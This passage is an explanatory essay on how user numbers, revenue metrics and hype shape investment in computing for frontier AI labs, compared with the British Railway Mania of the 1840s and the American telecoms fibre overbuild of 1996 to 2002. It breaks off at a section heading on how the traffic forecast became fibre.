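# How user numbers, revenue and hype drive investment in computing for frontier AI

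## How users and revenue turn into spending on AI computing

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. They all need compute, the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI models. Most of it consists of specialised chips in large data centres. Spending on chips, buildings and power equipment counts as capital spending (capex) because these assets last for years. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the research group Epoch AI expected global capital spending on AI to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output.

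Companies commit money to AI computing before anyone knows how much the capacity will earn. They justify the spending by pointing to user numbers, revenue growth and what they expect future models to do.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a compute feedback loop, in which "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), calls the same loop a flywheel in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. Friar reports that between 2023 and 2025 the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew about ninefold and its revenue about tenfold, and concludes that even more compute would have brought in customers faster. That may be right, but the figures are just as consistent with the reverse, that having more customers let OpenAI afford more compute, and in a feedback loop both are true. The figures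 therefore don't show how much revenue another data centre would bring in.

### The chain, link by link

Demand for computing starts with people using models. When a programmer asks Claude to repair some code, the model produces its answer as a series of tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), and each token requires a new round of calculation on a chip that someone has to own or rent. An AI company therefore pays for compute every time a customer uses its product, whereas a company that has written a word processor can supply another copy for almost nothing. An agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, can run for hours on a single instruction.

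AI companies spend money on computing to develop future models as well as to serve customers. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report from the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. About four fifths of that total therefore went on future models.

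Labs earn revenue from usage by selling subscriptions, charging by the amount of use, or showing advertisements to free users. Labs set the prices, and customers decide how much to buy.

Next, the lab's managers forecast demand years ahead, because infrastructure takes that long to plan and build. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists the evidence behind the company's decisions: growth in users and workloads, commitments from business customers, use of its models by outside developers, revenue, utilisation (how much of existing capacity is busy) and progress in the models. Most of these are facts about the present, but assessing progress in the models also involves judging how much they will improve. A lab that expects a much better model next year will want more capacity than its present sales require.

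OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, and they raise money from investors to cover any rent their revenue does not. The owners of the data centres pay for construction. The largest owners are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), whose executives can borrow or use cash from older businesses such as advertising. Neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI chips, usually borrow heavily to buy them. Their lenders therefore also have a say in the spending, and they look closely at who has promised to rent the chips.

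Such a promise is a purchase commitment, a contract to buy or lease capacity in future years. Once it has these commitments, the hyperscaler or neocloud orders chips, and a chipmaker such as Nvidia decides how many to produce and which buyers to supply first. Sometimes a supplier also lends to its customer or invests in it, which is called vendor financing. Amazon and Alphabet, for example, both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud spending, so outsiders can hardly tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*).

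Chips take time to install after they arrive. CoreWeave, a neocloud, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. Buildings and power connections take much longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the lead time, the delay between deciding to build capacity and using it, grows with project size. Investors who are unsure of their returns will then tend to build in steps, waiting to see what each one earns before deciding on the next.

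Once the capacity is running, the lab divides it between research, training and serving customers. If the next model is better, people use it more, which supports further spending on computing. The step from more capacity to more use is the least certain, because no contract can guarantee that a larger training run will produce something people want to buy.

Hyperscalers also build data centres to meet demand from outside the labs. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) together used 20 to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding the labs inside Google and Meta probably still left the total under half. Much of the rest ran other systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media.

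### What the metrics measure

*Weekly active users* are the people who used a product at least once in a week, whether or not they paid. Somebody who asks one question counts the same as an engineer who runs agents all day, though the engineer may need thousands of times more compute. *Paying users* are a better guide to income, but a subscriber on a flat fee can cost more to serve than the fee brings in. Neither count captures businesses that pay by the token. Herrera and Kahn report that enterprise customers paying this way supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

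*Run-rate revenue* is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, so an extra $100 million of usage in one four-week window adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. Ehsan reports that this method gave a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. Four times the company's revenue for the quarter to September is about $68 billion. Both figures are sound, and they differ because they cover different periods and Anthropic is growing fast. Anthropic warns that the run rate is not a forecast.

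*Booked revenue* is what a company reports under accounting rules for services it has already delivered. It is the most reliable of these figures but the last to become available. Comparisons between labs can still mislead, because labs may book the same kind of sale differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud company's platform, You and Bye explain, OpenAI books only the share that the cloud company passes on, while Anthropic books the whole price. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20 (an invented split), OpenAI books $80 and Anthropic books $100.

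An *order backlog* is the value of contracts that a company has signed but not yet fulfilled. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, about 44 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because most of Anthropic's customers pay as they go and never enter the backlog (the company booked more than $10.8 billion in the June quarter alone). But those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and Anthropic would still owe much of the $475 billion. The cloud companies count Anthropic's commitments in their own backlogs, which look like secure demand but depend on a few fast-growing customers continuing to grow.

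*Tokens processed* measure the volume of work that passes through the models. OpenAI argues that customers pay for a finished task and care little about the tokens behind it. Without changing the GPT-5.6 Sol model itself, its engineers changed how the model retained its earlier reasoning and managed context. Its score on one set of test puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced one-sixth as many tokens. After price cuts in July 2026, a million output tokens cost $12 from one OpenAI model and $1.20 from another, so tokens could rise tenfold without increasing revenue if customers moved to the cheaper model.

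### The accelerator effect

Investment depends more on how fast demand grows than on how high it is. Economists call this the accelerator effect. If each unit of demand needs one unit of capacity, and capacity never wears out, a company that can already meet demand needs to invest only when demand grows.

| Year | Demand at start | Demand at end | Growth in demand | Capacity added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
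| First | 100 | 200 | 100% | 100 |
| Second | 200 | 400 | 100% | 200 |
| Third, if growth slows | 400 | 600 | 50% | 200 |
| Third, if growth stops | 400 | 400 | 0% | 0 |

If demand reaches 600 in the third year, customers use half as much again as before, yet builders order no more than they did the previous year. A chipmaker that expanded its factories for another doubling now has too many of them. Had demand risen only to 500, still a healthy 25%, orders would have halved. And if demand merely holds steady at 400, orders vanish. (In reality chips do wear out. If a fifth of the 400 units need replacing each year, suppliers still sell 80.)

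Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show the first half of this mechanism. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters, and by about $5.4 billion between the second and third. Although revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, the increase in dollars was a fifth smaller than in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company also returned to an operating loss. If orders for computing capacity had mechanically followed the size of these revenue increases, they would have fallen too.

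There is no sign that they did. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in that quarter, growing about fourfold a year. One reason is that these bills largely reflect contracts from earlier quarters. Another is that much of the compute goes to research, which depends more on the lab's ambitions for its next model than on last quarter's sales. A single weak quarter is also limited evidence, given that the run rate then rose by about $10 billion in October alone.

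The computing capacity needed to meet a given level of demand can also change. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, which lets the same chips handle more work, although cheaper service may also attract more use. Shortages can instead increase orders relative to demand. Wang and Chen (2026) warn in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that buyers who fear a shortage may order the same chips twice. Suppliers then see extra demand that disappears once chips are plentiful, which makes the accelerator effect's swings in investment larger.

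### Bubbles and overbuilding

A bubble exists when prices stand above what expected future earnings can justify, and hopes of resale hold them there. Wang and Chen take the idea from the economist Joseph Stiglitz and write it as

$$P_t = F_t + B_t$$

where $P_t$ is the price of an asset at time $t$, $F_t$ its fundamental value (what its future earnings are worth today) and $B_t$ the bubble. Say a share is worth $60 on its expected earnings but sells for $100. A buyer who wants a 10% return will pay the extra $40 only if the next buyer is likely to pay at least $44 for the same part. The bubble has to keep growing at the rate of return that investors require, for as long as it lasts. This is why a buyer can know that a price is too high and still act sensibly in paying it.

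Nobody can observe $F_t$, which for a young technology depends on earnings many years away. A price may therefore look too high only because the analyst's estimate of $F_t$ is too low. Wang and Chen cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not reliably predict poor returns on average. A boom in prices is thus a reason for caution, but only weak evidence that shares are overpriced.

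Overbuilding concerns physical capacity, so it can happen whatever share prices do. Under Wang and Chen's test for it, each year's AI revenue should at least cover the cost of the equipment spread over its useful life, running costs and the return that investors require. A $100 billion data centre that costs $10 billion a year to run and has to return 8% needs $38 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasts five years. If better chips make it obsolete after three, it needs about $51 billion. An owner who planned on five years would then lose money, even if customers found the service just as valuable.

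So companies can overbuild even a useful technology. Several may each build for the same customers, or competition may force prices down until most of the benefit goes to users. Wang and Chen add that hyperscalers spend partly in self-defence, since a cloud company that fails to invest may lose its customers to one that does; such spending can make sense for each company and still earn all of them a poor return. As of May 2026, they judged AI to be a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They saw more danger in thinly profitable application companies and speculative data-centre projects than in the leading chipmakers, which already had large revenues and high margins.

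### The hype cycle and economic narratives

Forecasts of demand depend on mood as well as data, and the best-known description of how that mood changes is the hype cycle, developed by the technology advisory firm Gartner. Gartner's analysts place each new technology on a curve with five phases: the innovation trigger, the peak of inflated expectations, the trough of disillusionment, the slope of enlightenment and the plateau of productivity. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) presented the curve as a way to help companies decide when to adopt a technology. People in the technology industry also take comfort from it because it implies that recovery follows the slump.

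The evidence for the hype cycle is weak. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, found that Gartner's own reports did not fit the model well. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, a review by the investor Michael Mullany, concluded that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well". *The Economist* extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, first published in August 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through a trough of despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. Cloud computing spread without a bust, while 3D printers never became a fixture in every home. These proportions are rough because the data record analysts' impressions of mood.

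Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) placed generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, past the peak of inflated expectations. Yet by You and Bye's figures, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic then rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to about $105 billion in August 2026. Gartner was charting expectations, so this growth does not strictly contradict its curve, but anyone who had used the curve's trough to forecast demand would have been badly wrong.

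The economist Robert Shiller gives a looser account in *Narrative Economics* (2019). He argues that stories about the economy spread from person to person much as diseases do, and he borrows the mathematics of epidemics to model them. Some people haven't heard the story yet, some are passing it on and some have lost interest. The story spreads as long as people start telling it faster than others stop, and it may return in a new form after it fades. True or not, it matters because people who believe it spend, lend and invest differently. Shiller relies heavily on counts of phrases in old newspapers and books. These counts can show that a story and a boom rose together, but they are much weaker evidence that the story caused the boom. Shiller also doesn't predict a recovery at the end.

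*What's Behind Technological Hype* (Funk, 2019) suggests that stories about technology tend towards optimism because online news spreads them and people who promote innovation for a living have professional reasons to keep them going. In decisions about computing investment, these stories have the most influence on forecasts, where there is least data to check them against. Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents and that more than 60% expected to within two years. A company that builds computing capacity for the 60% is relying on stated intentions, and Gartner also expects businesses to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

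### Share prices, spending and capabilities

People who say that the AI bubble will burst may mean that share prices will fall, that capital spending will fall, or that AI will improve more slowly. Any of these can happen without the others.

A correction is a large fall in an industry's share prices, whether or not spending falls too. It makes money harder to raise, which hurts labs and neoclouds first because they depend on outside funds. A hyperscaler with positive free cash flow (the cash its operations generate, minus capital spending) can keep building, and purchase commitments remain binding whatever the share price. The 2024 *Economist* article opened with a correction in which shares in Western AI companies had dropped by 10% in about a month. Yet OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled that year and tripled again the next.

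When spending falls, the compute stock, meaning all the capacity in place at a given time, still grows, but more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the year-end total was added that year. If companies had added only the same amount in 2026, the stock would still have grown by two thirds. Chips also become roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so a flat budget buys more every year. And because the frontier labs use less than half of the total, they can expand for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI therefore sees no reason for progress to stop abruptly if spending levels off, although it regards the growth of compute as the main physical trend behind that progress, and flat spending would slow that growth.

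AI progress could also slow before revenue does. You and Bye write that if models stopped improving tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for some time, because many people and businesses have yet to adopt existing AI. Companies that judge demand by revenue might then keep ordering chips well after models had stopped improving.

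## British railways in the 1840s

Between 1843 and 1850, Britain more than tripled its railway network in an investment boom known as the Railway Mania. Nearly all the money came from private investors, most of them individuals. Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but construction spending did not peak until 1847, and in 1850 companies still spent as much as they had in 1845.

### From old lines to new forecasts

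The first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. A mania smaller than that of the 1840s followed in the middle of the decade, and its lines expanded the network from about 200 miles in 1833 to 2,000 in 1843. For years these lines looked like a bad investment. They cost about twice the original estimates, and a long depression left many shareholders struggling to pay for them. Then good harvests revived trade, and dividends rose. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes the 1830s episode as a wildly speculative mania that still made money for its investors. In the 1840s, railway enthusiasts could therefore answer doubters by pointing out that doubters had been wrong about the 1830s lines.

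Promoters forecast a new line's revenue with the help of specialists called traffic takers, who counted the people and goods already moving along the route by road and canal. They usually assumed that a railway would double the number of passengers. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko examined their record in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). On six prominent lines, revenue in 1843 was 80% of what the traffic takers had forecast in 1836, and he thinks it was within 5 or 10% of the forecasts by 1845. Profits in 1843 were 89% of the forecast. But the lines had cost £11.6 million instead of £5.7 million, so the return on capital was 4.5% instead of the promised 10.3%.

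By 1845 almost everyone believed that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations". This was true of passenger numbers. Thirteen established lines carried 2.3 times as many passengers in 1846 as their promoters had forecast. But most of these passengers made short trips, and some paid less per mile than expected. A railway that plans for 1,000 passengers at ten shillings each and gets 2,000 at five earns no more than it planned. Investors concluded from the passenger numbers that the traffic takers were too cautious. Official forecasts put the return on the new lines at about 7%, but many shareholders took that as a minimum and hoped for 10%, which a few of the best old lines were paying.

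### Parliament and the calls

A railway company needed Parliament's approval because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters had to file their plans by 30 November. In the session that began early the next year, committees heard evidence for and against each route, including its traffic forecast. Promoters filed about 800 schemes for the 1845 deadline. Odlyzko found that hardly anyone publicly asked whether the country could supply enough traffic for all of them.

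Investors could back so many schemes because they paid very little at first. Campbell reports in *Bubbles and Leverage* (2010) that subscribers to new railways put down, on average, less than 10% of what they would eventually owe. They paid the rest in instalments, known as calls, when the company needed money for construction.

Suppose a £20 share requires a £2 deposit. If investors come to expect the fully paid share to be worth £22, the partly paid share is worth about £4 (£22 minus the £18 still owed). A 10% rise therefore doubles the subscriber's deposit, and a 10% fall wipes it out. Campbell calculates that in 1845 new railway shares beat the railway market by an average of 107% on their first day of trading. At the peak, almost 200 new railways were listed on a stock exchange, but their shareholders had paid in enough to build fewer than twenty.

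Shareholders owed the remaining money as a debt. Under an Act of 1845, a company could sue a shareholder who was two months late with a call, or begin to confiscate the shares. Some shareholders defaulted anyway. Even before the Mania, one company, the Cheltenham and Great Western, had confiscated about a quarter of its shares, and Campbell finds that people defaulted more often when the payment due exceeded what the share would then be worth. But calls fell due whatever the share price, much like AI spending already under contract. Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that calls also pushed share prices down, because investors had to find the cash.

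### Two years from the price peak to the building peak

*Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) presents a weekly share index for the railways that were already running when the Mania began. The index started at 1,000 in January 1843 and peaked at 1,717 on 8 August 1845. By the end of November it had fallen 18.4%, as potato blight and a poor harvest hit the economy, the Bank of England raised interest rates and the scale of the new railway plans became clear. It held steady through 1846, declined from January 1847 and ended 1850 at 734. Odlyzko uses a different index, which fell by 64% between July 1845 and October 1849.

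The table gives Odlyzko's figures for authorisations, spending and the size of the network. The shares of national income and the miles opened are calculated from these figures.

| Year | Miles authorised | Construction spending (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles opened | Miles in service | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 105 | 2,044 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 104 | 2,148 | 2,328 |
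| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 293 | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 595 | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 909 | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 1,400 | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | – | 24.8 | 4.2% | 687 | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 589 | 6,621 | 1,918 |

Construction spending thus peaked about two years after share prices, and the opening of new track about three years after. An older estimate cited by Campbell puts spending in 1847 at 6.7% of British GDP instead of 7.3%. Either figure is a far larger share than Epoch AI's forecast for AI spending in 2026, which was almost 1% of world output. Odlyzko notes that in 1847 the labourers building railways outnumbered the British Army by about two to one.

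Authorisations of new railways began to fall much sooner than spending did. They peaked in the 1846 parliamentary session and fell by 70% the next year. Falling share prices discouraged new projects well before they stopped work on railways already under way.

Part of the delay came from the time needed to approve and build a railway. Schemes that promoters filed in November 1845 reached Parliament in 1846, and a company typically needed another year to begin work and several more to complete it. But shareholders also had reasons to continue after they had lost their enthusiasm. Odlyzko writes that so much money had gone into the lines that finishing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for none. For example, a railway that cost £1 million and earned a profit of £20,000 a year would return 2%, too little to justify starting it. But once the company had spent £800,000,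 spending the last £200,000 would bring in the whole £20,000 a year, a return of 10%.

Many shareholders also expected a recovery. The average dividend on established railways kept rising until July 1847, when it reached 7.3% of paid-in capital, up from 4.4% at the start of 1843. People remembered that shares had slumped while the 1830s lines were being built and then recovered. They blamed the new slump on the calls and assumed prices would rebound when the calls ended.

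Established companies also expanded to defend their traffic. A rival's new line could take it, so they often built, bought or leased routes to keep the rival out. The returns could be very poor. Campbell cites an inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway, which found in 1849 that the parts of its network authorised before the Mania yielded 7.0%, those authorised in 1845 yielded 0.6% and those authorised in 1846 yielded less than 0.1%.

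Construction continued through a severe financial crisis in the autumn of 1847. In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would drop much of their planned construction. In 1849 companies cut their dividends sharply, and investigators exposed the creative accounting of George Hudson, the most famous railway chairman of the time. Parliament authorised nearly 9,800 miles of railway between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852. Commitments made during the boom kept spending high for years, but companies eventually dropped or postponed almost half of what they had planned.

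### Could investors have known?

Odlyzko thinks that investors suffered from a "collective hallucination" that simple arithmetic would have dispelled. Supporters of the Mania talked of building a network of at least 20,000 miles within a few years, at an official cost of about £20,000 a mile, or £400 million. He estimates that the railways would have needed about £60 million of revenue a year by 1850 or 1852 to earn the returns investors hoped for. That was more than 10% of GDP and about as much as the government collected in taxes. Railway revenue was £6 million in 1845 and £15 million in 1852.

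Even the official forecasts of a 7% return proved far too high. Odlyzko estimates that construction cost about 50% more than planned, that revenue fell 30 to 40% short, and that running the trains took half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. These errors compound. For example, a line expected to cost £1 million and make a £70,000 profit needs revenue of about £117,000. If revenue falls 35% short, the line takes in £76,000 and keeps £38,000 after running costs, which is a 2.5% return on an actual cost of £1.5 million. The industry as a whole did about as badly, with established railways paying an average dividend of 2.9% at the end of 1850.

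Campbell, a financial historian at Queen's University Belfast, takes a more favourable view of investors, arguing that they were short-sighted but rational. He compares dividend yields (the dividend divided by the share price). A low yield means that buyers pay a lot for each pound of dividend, which makes sense if they expect dividends to grow. At the peak in August 1845, established railways yielded 3.15% on average and other large companies 4.26%. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, Campbell tested whether railway shares were more expensive than other shares of similar size and risk. They were in 80 weeks before he accounted for later dividend changes, in none after he allowed for actual changes over the following two years, and in 41 when he allowed for six years of changes. He concludes that investors predicted dividends well for the next two years and badly after that, but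 priced railways consistently with other shares given what they expected.

In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and John Turner dispute the idea that novices caused the boom. Odlyzko describes most Mania investors as new to shares, but Campbell and Turner went through extensive investor records and found very few who were naive. Railway insiders invested large sums of their own and did no better than other experienced investors, which is evidence against a swindle. The press does not seem to have driven the boom either. In *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, Campbell, Turner and Walker found no evidence that the tone of newspaper coverage made the Mania worse or ended it, and they think newspapers mattered mainly as a source of facts. That counts against the simplest version of the view that stories cause booms, though people also spread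 stories by talking.

Campbell's test uses the dividends that companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected, so it can't distinguish foresight from luck. A more serious weakness is that a share is a claim on decades of dividends, and correctly predicting two years of them justifies only a small part of its price. The main test also covers only railways that were already paying dividends. Campbell shows that shares in new lines traded at lower prices relative to capital than those of established railways, but that discount would do little to compensate investors if the line went on to earn 0.6%.

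Odlyzko's argument relies on hindsight. Investors in 1845 had no GDP statistics, and the railways of the 1830s had just done better than sceptics predicted. Campbell adds that investors could hardly have predicted the severity of the economic troubles of the late 1840s. The case against investors is much stronger from the summer of 1846. By then Parliament had authorised about 8,000 miles of railway in three sessions, and the revenue of existing lines was public. In October the science writer Dionysius Lardner published a survey that pointed towards meagre profits, yet railway shares held steady for the rest of the year.

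The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that investors misjudged the long run. Campbell and Turner's account may be the more worrying one for later booms, since it implies that experienced people with sensible methods and good short-term forecasts can still pay for far too much capacity.

### Perez's theory of installation and deployment

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez made the best-known case that such episodes are useful. In her theory, every great technology spreads in two stages. During installation, investors looking for high returns back the new technology, and early successes draw in more money until the boom becomes a frenzy. The frenzy pays for more infrastructure than sober calculation would support. A crash follows, then a turning point at which governments and businesses adapt their rules and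 habits. During deployment, which is calmer, firms throughout the economy learn to use what the frenzy left behind. At that stage, Perez writes in a passage quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery, "the fabric of the whole economy is rewoven and reshaped". She places the railway frenzy in the 1840s and its turning point at the end of that decade.

The 1850s fit her account well. Railway investment settled at around £10 million a year, a quarter of its peak. Railway revenue doubled between 1850 and 1860, and Britain entered a long period of economic growth. Odlyzko cautions that the growth had several causes and that nobody can say how much of it came from the railways.

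The decades on either side of the 1840s fit Perez's theory badly. The mania of the 1830s was also a frenzy, about half the size of the later one. Its lines went on to succeed, but there was no long calm between the two manias. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes another huge boom, which added about as much track as that of the 1840s and also ended in a crash, in the middle of what should have been the calm stage under the theory. Each exception the theory allows makes it less useful for predicting what follows a particular crash, even if, as a defender of Perez could reply, surges of this kind are never tidy.

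Britain was unusual in relying on private speculation to build its railways. In other countries, including the United States, governments helped to finance railways. The British case can't show that the lines would have gone unbuilt without a speculative frenzy.

Roehner (2003) reviewed Perez's book and admired both its subject and its method. In the 1980s, Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak had argued that theorists of long technological waves must show what causes each wave and why another should follow, as well as finding a pattern in the dates. Perez does offer a mechanism, but she has only five revolutions to test it on, and she identifies their turning points in retrospect. Her theory gives some reason to expect that people will eventually use overbuilt infrastructure, but it is much less help in predicting how long that will take.

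### What survived the bust

The railways survived, and the network grew from 6,621 miles in 1850 to 10,433 in 1860. It peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, roughly the size that the enthusiasts of 1845 had wanted within a few years. The network was wasteful, with many duplicate routes, but Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners in the 1840s would probably have designed a worse one, because they would have shared the mistaken ideas of their time about where traffic and growth came from.

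Traffic kept growing throughout the bust, and total railway revenue rose every year from 1843 to 1857. Revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848 because companies were opening track faster than customers could fill it, and it did not pass its 1845 level again until 1856. Goods revenue grew fastest, from £2.2 million in 1845 to £14.2 million in 1860, by which time it exceeded passenger revenue. Companies could wait for demand to catch up partly because track and tunnels built in 1847 could still carry trains ten years later. Overbuilt fibre also remained usable for years, but AI chips become obsolete much sooner.

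Ordinary shareholders earned poor returns during the wait. According to Campbell's figures, someone who bought established railway shares at the peak in August 1845 had lost 44% by the end of 1850, even with dividends included. Someone who bought in January 1843, before the boom, had gained 7% after eight years, compared with 57% for shares in other large companies. Almost all of those who had lent the railways money, held preference shares or sold their own lines to bigger companies did very well. Ordinary shareholders saw only modest improvement over the next two decades, with dividends barely returning to their level before the Mania.

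## American telecoms networks, 1996 to 2002

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies buried millions of miles of optical fibre because they expected internet traffic to grow more than tenfold a year. From 1997 traffic only doubled each year, and it was still nearly doubling annually in September 2002. By then the companies were using 2.7% of their fibre, as Dreazen reported in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, and most long-distance data carriers had filed for bankruptcy.

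Railway promoters had at least sent out traffic takers, but many of the telecoms builders relied on a figure from one of their competitors.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The figure came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNET ran the largest internet backbone (a long-distance network that links smaller ones). In a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi, UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days and said demand would far outstrip supply.

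In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* gave official standing to the claim about how fast traffic was doubling. Its second chapter credits the estimate to UUNET, but its introduction states it as fact. The Associated Press then reported it as something "the government said". Vice President Al Gore repeated it too, according to Sidak (2003), as did the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote in a 2000 book, without citing a source, that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi, 2000), by an FCC economist, observed that such claims had "expanded in generality and authority with repetition and distance from the source".

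People with something to sell told investors that demand would fill the new networks. In April 1998 Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, promoted the fibre company Level 3 by comparing bandwidth (the amount of data a connection can carry per second) to an attic, which always fills up. In late 2000 the head of Level 3 told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, he took this as proof that American fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

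Odlyzko (2010) concluded that between 1997 and 2001 UUNET's executives were usually describing the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the internet. Galbi cites an account from inside UUNET that the company measured capacity by multiplying the bandwidth of its lines by their length. By that measure, a network that grew from 100 miles to 1,000 with the same bandwidth would count as ten times larger, even if it carried no more data.

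WorldCom denied intentionally misleading anyone. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer and a senior vice president there, told Dreazen that the figure honestly described the demand the company saw from its customers. That defence doesn't cover everything its executives said. In September 2000 UUNET's chief operating officer told the *Washington Post* that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years, which is a claim about use rather than one company's cables.

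### What Coffman and Odlyzko measured

Before Andrew Odlyzko studied the Railway Mania, he worked at AT&T's research laboratory, where he and his colleague Kerry Coffman tried to measure how fast the internet was really growing. Until the end of 1994 this was easy, because the US government paid for the main backbone and its operators measured the traffic. The backbone carried about 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) in December 1994. Then private companies took over, and most kept their figures secret, so Coffman and Odlyzko estimated traffic from the networks that did publish statistics and from other indirect evidence.

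In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) put backbone traffic at about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996, roughly 90 times the level two years earlier. It had doubled about every 112 days, so O'Dell's figure was nearly right for that period. Web browsers and flat-rate pricing had just brought the general public onto the internet. But by 1997 traffic was again doubling about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s.

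The two growth rates lead to very different networks within three years:

| Time elapsed | Traffic if it doubles every 100 days | Traffic if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| One year | 13 | 2 |
| Two years | 158 | 4 |
| Three years | 1,978 | 8 |

After three years, the first forecast is almost 250 times the second. A carrier that built its network for the first forecast but received the traffic in the second would use 0.4% of its capacity.

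Anyone could have used simple arithmetic to test the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 17-million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that each of America's 150 million internet users would then have been receiving about 5 million bits per second, day and night. Most people at the time had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits per second.

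Contrary to popular belief, users did not always fill new capacity at once. In May 1998 JANET, the network for British universities, doubled the capacity of its link across the Atlantic. Its press release described brisk use of the new capacity, but daily statistics showed that traffic rose by less than a third. Weekday use of the link fell from almost 60% of capacity to about 35%.

Because the evidence after 1994 was patchy, Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" to mean any growth between 70% and 150% a year. Some experts thought growth was faster. Larry Roberts, who had led the development of the internet's predecessor, the Arpanet, said traffic was growing fourfold a year in early 2001. According to Caslon, an online reference guide, Odlyzko questioned Roberts's figures and Cerf thought 80% to 100% a year more likely. Even fourfold growth would multiply traffic by only 64 in three years.

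Coffman and Odlyzko had published their first estimate in October 1998, in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*. It changed few minds, and in 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers on a mailing list why. According to his summary of their replies, newcomers at small companies had tended to believe the claim because their own traffic was growing so fast; one had seen it grow a thousandfold in two years. Veterans at large networks knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false but didn't say so in public, some because they were reluctant to criticise a fellow engineer in front of outsiders. Executives at Genuity, a large independent network, feared that correcting the figure would make people suspect the company of losing market share.

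The myth that internet traffic grew tenfold a year also helped managers win budgets. At the end of 2000, the managers of AT&T's internet service were still repeating it to customers, although AT&T's own traffic was growing only about fourfold. Odlyzko convinced them that internet traffic was in fact doubling each year, which meant that AT&T was gaining market share, not losing it. Many people at the meeting seemed disappointed by this good news. Telling the corporation that AT&T was losing share had been a good way to get more money from it.

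### How the forecast became fibre

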